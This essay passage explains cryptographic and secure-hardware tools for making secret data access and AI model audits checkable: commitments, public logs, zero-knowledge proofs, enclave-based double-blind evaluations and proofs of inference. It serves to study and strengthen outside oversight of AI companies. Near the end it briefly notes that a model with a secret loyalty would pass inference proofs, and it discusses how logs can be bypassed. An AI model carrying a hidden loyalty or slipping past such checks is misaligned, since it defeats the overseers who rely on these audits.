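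Filtered transparency would reveal less and is closer to what METR already does, so governments would probably find it easier to accept. But the public would again have to trust a small group of auditors. Even the fully open version would do little for users worried about who reads their chats, because customer data would remain private and the public would not see how staff handled it.

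## Cryptographic records that make secret access checkable

An AI company can keep its users' chats private and still give outsiders evidence of how its staff handle them. It publishes coded records that reveal nothing by themselves and nobody can change later, then proves specific facts about their contents. This takes five tools, which cryptographers developed for other purposes.

### Five tools

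A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who has kept a file's hash can therefore tell whether the file has changed since.

A hash alone can give away a secret. If a record contains only the name of one of a company's 3,000 employees, an outsider can hash all 3,000 names and see which result matches. The record's owner prevents this by adding a long random string before hashing:

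commitment = hash(record, random string)

A commitment works like a sealed envelope on public display. Outsiders can't see the record inside, and the owner can't swap it for another. To open it, the owner publishes the record and the random string, and anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the commitment.

An append-only public log is a list that people can add to but cannot edit unnoticed. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, represents the whole list. The log's keeper can then prove that an entry is in the log, and that today's log is yesterday's with new entries at the end. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. Web browsers already rely on such logs, as Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) explain in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*.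 A browser accepts the certificate that confirms a website's identity only with proof that a public log contains it. A corrupt issuer therefore can't create a usable fake certificate without leaving public evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose Alice wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks Alice whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Modern proofs replace the repeated questions with a short string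 that anyone can check by computer.

Multi-party computation lets several people calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose three judges issued 4, 7 and 2 surveillance orders. Each judge splits their number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other two.

| | Piece for judge A | Piece for judge B | Piece for judge C | Secret number |
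|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 51 | −80 | 33 | 4 |
| Judge B | −12 | 64 | −45 | 7 |
| Judge C | 28 | −9 | −17 | 2 |
| Published sum | 67 | −25 | −29 | Total: 13 |

Each judge publishes only the sum of the pieces they hold. The three sums add up to the true total, but they don't reveal how many orders each judge issued. Two judges who told each other their own numbers could still find the third's by subtraction, as with any published total.

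### Checking secret surveillance orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, combined these tools in a system for American surveillance orders. Judges often seal the orders that police use to obtain users' data from technology companies, and forbid the companies to tell the users. Stephen Smith, a judge who handled such requests, complained that courts forget to unseal many of the orders, and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance takes place. The system would work as follows:

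1. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public log, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police send the order to the company. They post a commitment to their request, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order a judge has posted.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the police's commitment, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that it sent only what the order covers.
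4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check that the order is the original.
5. At regular intervals, the courts use multi-party computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google.

In 2016 authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. In this system, a forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

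Even an unreadable entry can reveal information. In a district with little crime, a gang might change its habits if it learned that the local judge had just approved surveillance. A judge could therefore sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts, and the police could prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one.

The calculations are fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges. Each judge would split their figure into twelve pieces and send one to each of twelve appeals courts, which would do the calculation. In tests, this method produced a total for 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds, while a direct calculation among 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes. The zero-knowledge proofs were 287 bytes long and took from a few seconds to a couple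 of minutes to create, and less than half a second to check.

These figures come from simulations on one computer with random data, and the 20 seconds don't include the time judges need to send their pieces. No court is known to have used the system. *AUDIT* (2018), MIT's project page for the system, lists the paper but no deployment.

The system also depends on some people behaving well. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts follow the procedure and that at least one of the twelve appeals courts keeps its pieces secret. Several institutions must also create the proof system's keys together, and at least one must destroy the random numbers it used, because anyone who had every institution's numbers could "prove" false statements. Most importantly, no technology can guarantee that the log entries match what happened. The company can report police who ask for more than the order allows,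 but if the two collude, they can post nothing. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to demand the log entries when prosecutors use the data at trial, but this helps little with intelligence surveillance, which seldom leads to a trial.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a scheme for cases where even the rules are secret. An agency proves that its hidden records comply with the hidden rules. It cannot back-date a record, and it remains accountable for records it deletes. In one version, the agency pays fees based on a record's contents, such as a fee for breaking a regulation, while the record stays private. The public learns that the agency followed its rules, but not whether the rules are any good. The scheme could still be useful for the US government's review of unreleased AI models. The NSA could commit to its classified threshold before testing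 and later prove that it had applied the same threshold to every developer.

### Three retrievals at an AI company

An AI company could use a similar scheme for its own staff. Suppose three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each need to open one user's conversation, and someone outside their team has to approve it first. Ana's retrieval would produce three entries in a public log.

| Entry | What stays secret | What the company posts |
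|---|---|---|
| Approval | "Ana may open chat 4417 to assess a threat", with the approver's signature | A commitment to the approval |
| Retrieval | "Ana opened chat 4417 at 10:42" | A commitment to the retrieval |
| Proof | Which approval belongs to which retrieval | A zero-knowledge proof that the employee and the chat match those in a signed approval on the log |

The proof also has to show that nobody has used the same approval before. Some digital currencies use a similar proof to stop people from spending a coin twice.

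After Ben and Chloe have done the same, the log contains three approvals, three retrievals and three proofs. Anyone can check the proofs and count three approved retrievals without learning who opened which chat or why. An inspector could pick one retrieval at random and require the company to open that retrieval's commitments in private. The company could not pass off an altered record, because it would not match the commitments. Several AI companies could use multi-party computation to publish an industry total without revealing their own figures.

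Suppose Ben also opens a former partner's chat without approval. If the company's software logs this, the log will contain a retrieval without a valid proof, and anyone can see that something is wrong. But if Ben copies the chat straight from the database, he leaves no entry, and the log still shows only three retrievals, each with a valid proof.

### No entry, no key

The company can close much of this gap by encrypting stored chats so that nobody can decrypt one without leaving an entry. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, compares this to a sealed envelope he left his parents as a teenager, containing a note of where he had gone. They could open it if he didn't come home on time, and if he did, he could check that it was still sealed.

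In the digital version, a secure device holds the only decryption key. To read a chat, Ana enters her request in the public log. She then sends the device one proof that the request is in the log and another that the log extends the version the device last checked. The device decrypts the chat only if both proofs are valid. An AI company could also make the device require the proof of approval.

The log's keeper might try to maintain two logs, one for the device and another for the public. Ryan therefore has the device regularly sign the root of its log together with a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the day's closing figure from a stock exchange. Users can compare this root with the log they see. If the company denies them the log, they should assume the company is decrypting their data.

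Everyone then has to trust whoever made the device. Cheval and colleagues describe spreading this trust by splitting the key among several trustees, such as charities. Each trustee runs simple software that uses its part of the key only after checking the log. Decryption is also fast enough to be practical. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system, described in *Accountable Decryption made Formal*, that decrypted data in about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the log.

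The bigger difficulty for an AI company is that a model needs the plain text of a chat to answer it. The company's computers hold that text while the model runs, and someone could save a copy that can be read without a key. To prevent this, the company would also have to run the model on hardware that its own staff cannot look into. Even then, Ana could photograph her screen after properly decrypting a chat.

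### Structured transparency

Letting outsiders check a model's internals raises a similar problem, because a company that shows them the weights risks losing control of the weights. Structured transparency means letting someone learn an agreed answer from data without seeing the rest. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, use a driving licence to illustrate the need for it. A barman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink, but has to look at the whole card to trust the date of birth on it.

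They divide the task into five requirements. For a test of a model's internals, these would mean roughly the following.

| Requirement | In a test of model internals |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The evaluator can't see the weights, and the company can't see the test |
| Output privacy | Nobody can use the results to reconstruct the weights or the test |
| Input verification | The evaluator can confirm that this is the right model |
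| Output verification | Both sides can confirm that the agreed test produced the results |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change these rules alone |

Bluemke and colleagues think that meeting these requirements can solve the problem of every overseer needing another overseer, because an auditor who learns only the answer has little to misuse. This protects well against leaks, but the auditor still has to ask the right question. For example, a test agreed in advance could not have replaced the interviews and judgment in METR's study of Anthropic's research.

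### Tests inside secure hardware

The most practical demonstrations use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says an enclave also guarantees that nobody can use debugging tools to watch or alter the programs inside, and that the hardware can sign a statement of which software is running. An outsider can check this statement, called an attestation, before sending in anything secret.

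In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google announced, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested a Gemini model in this way. The evaluators were AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, and the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that no model had ever processed. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

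1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other advantage.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. Google uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both in encrypted form. Each side also submits the code it wants to run.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts, if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
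5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to the agreed recipients.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, had run a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, described in its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. That trial used a public model and public questions, so neither side risked exposing confidential information.

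The enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, according to an Nvidia figure that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) likewise argues that routine outside checks will need simpler bureaucracy as well as better technology.

The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Opening all of Google's code to inspection would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI accepted the test without it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm that it matched the published source code. Google's services, running in Google's cloud, signed and verified the attestation. The test used a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, while the largest models need many.

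This test examined only the model's answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has read the activations of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, inside enclaves on eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclaves added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use, because reading activations makes the main processor and the GPUs exchange many more messages, each of which the enclave has to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so the trial didn't show that a company would risk secret ones. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design for secret models and describes the hardware as ready. Developers still have to build and test the layer that would show evaluators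 useful signals without exposing the weights.

Enclaves could also help ordinary users. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that posts a model's test results to a public log and lets users confirm that the same model is answering them. xAI could use a similar method to show that Grok is running the system prompt it publishes. The prototype could not use a GPU, so processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. GPU enclaves like those in the 2026 tests should avoid most of that cost.

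All of these systems depend on the hardware maker to keep its signing keys secret and not collude with the cloud provider. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makes of hardware. This would make the result more trustworthy, but it would also make leaks more likely, because a flaw in any one make could expose the weights. NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

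### Proofs about a model's outputs

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a hardware maker. A company would commit to a model's weights and then prove that an answer came from those weights, without revealing them. This could expose a company that gave auditors one model and users another.

Until recently such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system would have needed about 23 days to generate commitments for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and 18 days to prove it.

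Newer methods are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the main steps of a 13-billion-parameter model's work on a 512-token text. With this method, a model 104 times larger than another took only about eight times as long. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the work. But speeds vary widely. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), even the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors.

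*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that is faster than a full zero-knowledge proof but gives a weaker guarantee. The company commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, then reveals the values along one path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for the full proof. However, the check covers only part of the calculation and reveals a few of the model's weights.

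Full proofs are still too slow to generate for every answer from a service with a billion users, but an inspector could demand them for a random sample. A valid proof would show which model produced an answer, but not whether that model is safe, so a model with a secret loyalty would also pass.

### Approvals, alarms and human judgment

A proof can show that someone approved access, but not that the approval was justified. The FBI's surveillance of Carter Page would probably have passed the checks that Frankle and colleagues propose, because judges had approved it. At an AI company, an approver who agreed to every request would also produce a log of valid proofs. Ryan also leaves open who may request decryption and in what circumstances.

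One answer is to let some people see what the commitments hide. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) describes a public log of warrants for users' encrypted messages, combined with a trusted oversight board. The board would receive a copy of every warrant that a service provider accepts and learn whom it targets. An AI inspector could have the same right to see approvals for reading chats, although the board's members would themselves have privileged access.

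Proofs also can't make anyone act. A company could post a commitment to every safety alarm, with a deadline for a response, so that outsiders could see when an alarm went unanswered. This would help with alarms nobody reads, but it would do little about alarms that staff read and dismiss, like the one at OpenAI on June 27. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, explains that people need mechanisms outside the log to contest decisions and hold operators accountable. Frankle and colleagues similarly leave punishment to the legal system.
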